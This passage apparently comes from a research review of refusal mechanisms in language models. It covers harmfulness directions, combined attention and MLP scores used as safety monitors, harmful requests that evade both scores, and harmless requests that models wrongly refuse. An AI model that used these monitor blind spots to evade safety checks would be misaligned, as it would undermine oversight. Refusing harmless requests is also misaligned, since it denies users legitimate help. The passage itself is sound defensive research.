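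A harmfulness direction carries over to some new settings. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) took a harmfulness direction from ordinary conversations and applied it to requests that reach the model through a tool call. The direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91.

Weng and colleagues combined a harmfulness score from attention with a refusal score from the MLPs to decide when to give the model a safety reminder. Across eight models, this led to fewer errors overall than either score alone. Some of the harmful requests that models had answered scored low on both, so no threshold on either score would catch them without many false alarms. Others had a weak refusal score but kept a fairly strong harmfulness score, so a harmfulness monitor can catch them.

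They also found that harmless requests that models refuse have higher harmfulness scores than other harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues had found that such requests look harmless at their last token. Both findings can be true if the scores are raised but still on the harmless side. In that case, a harmfulness monitor with a strict threshold would flag some of the same harmless requests that the model refuses.
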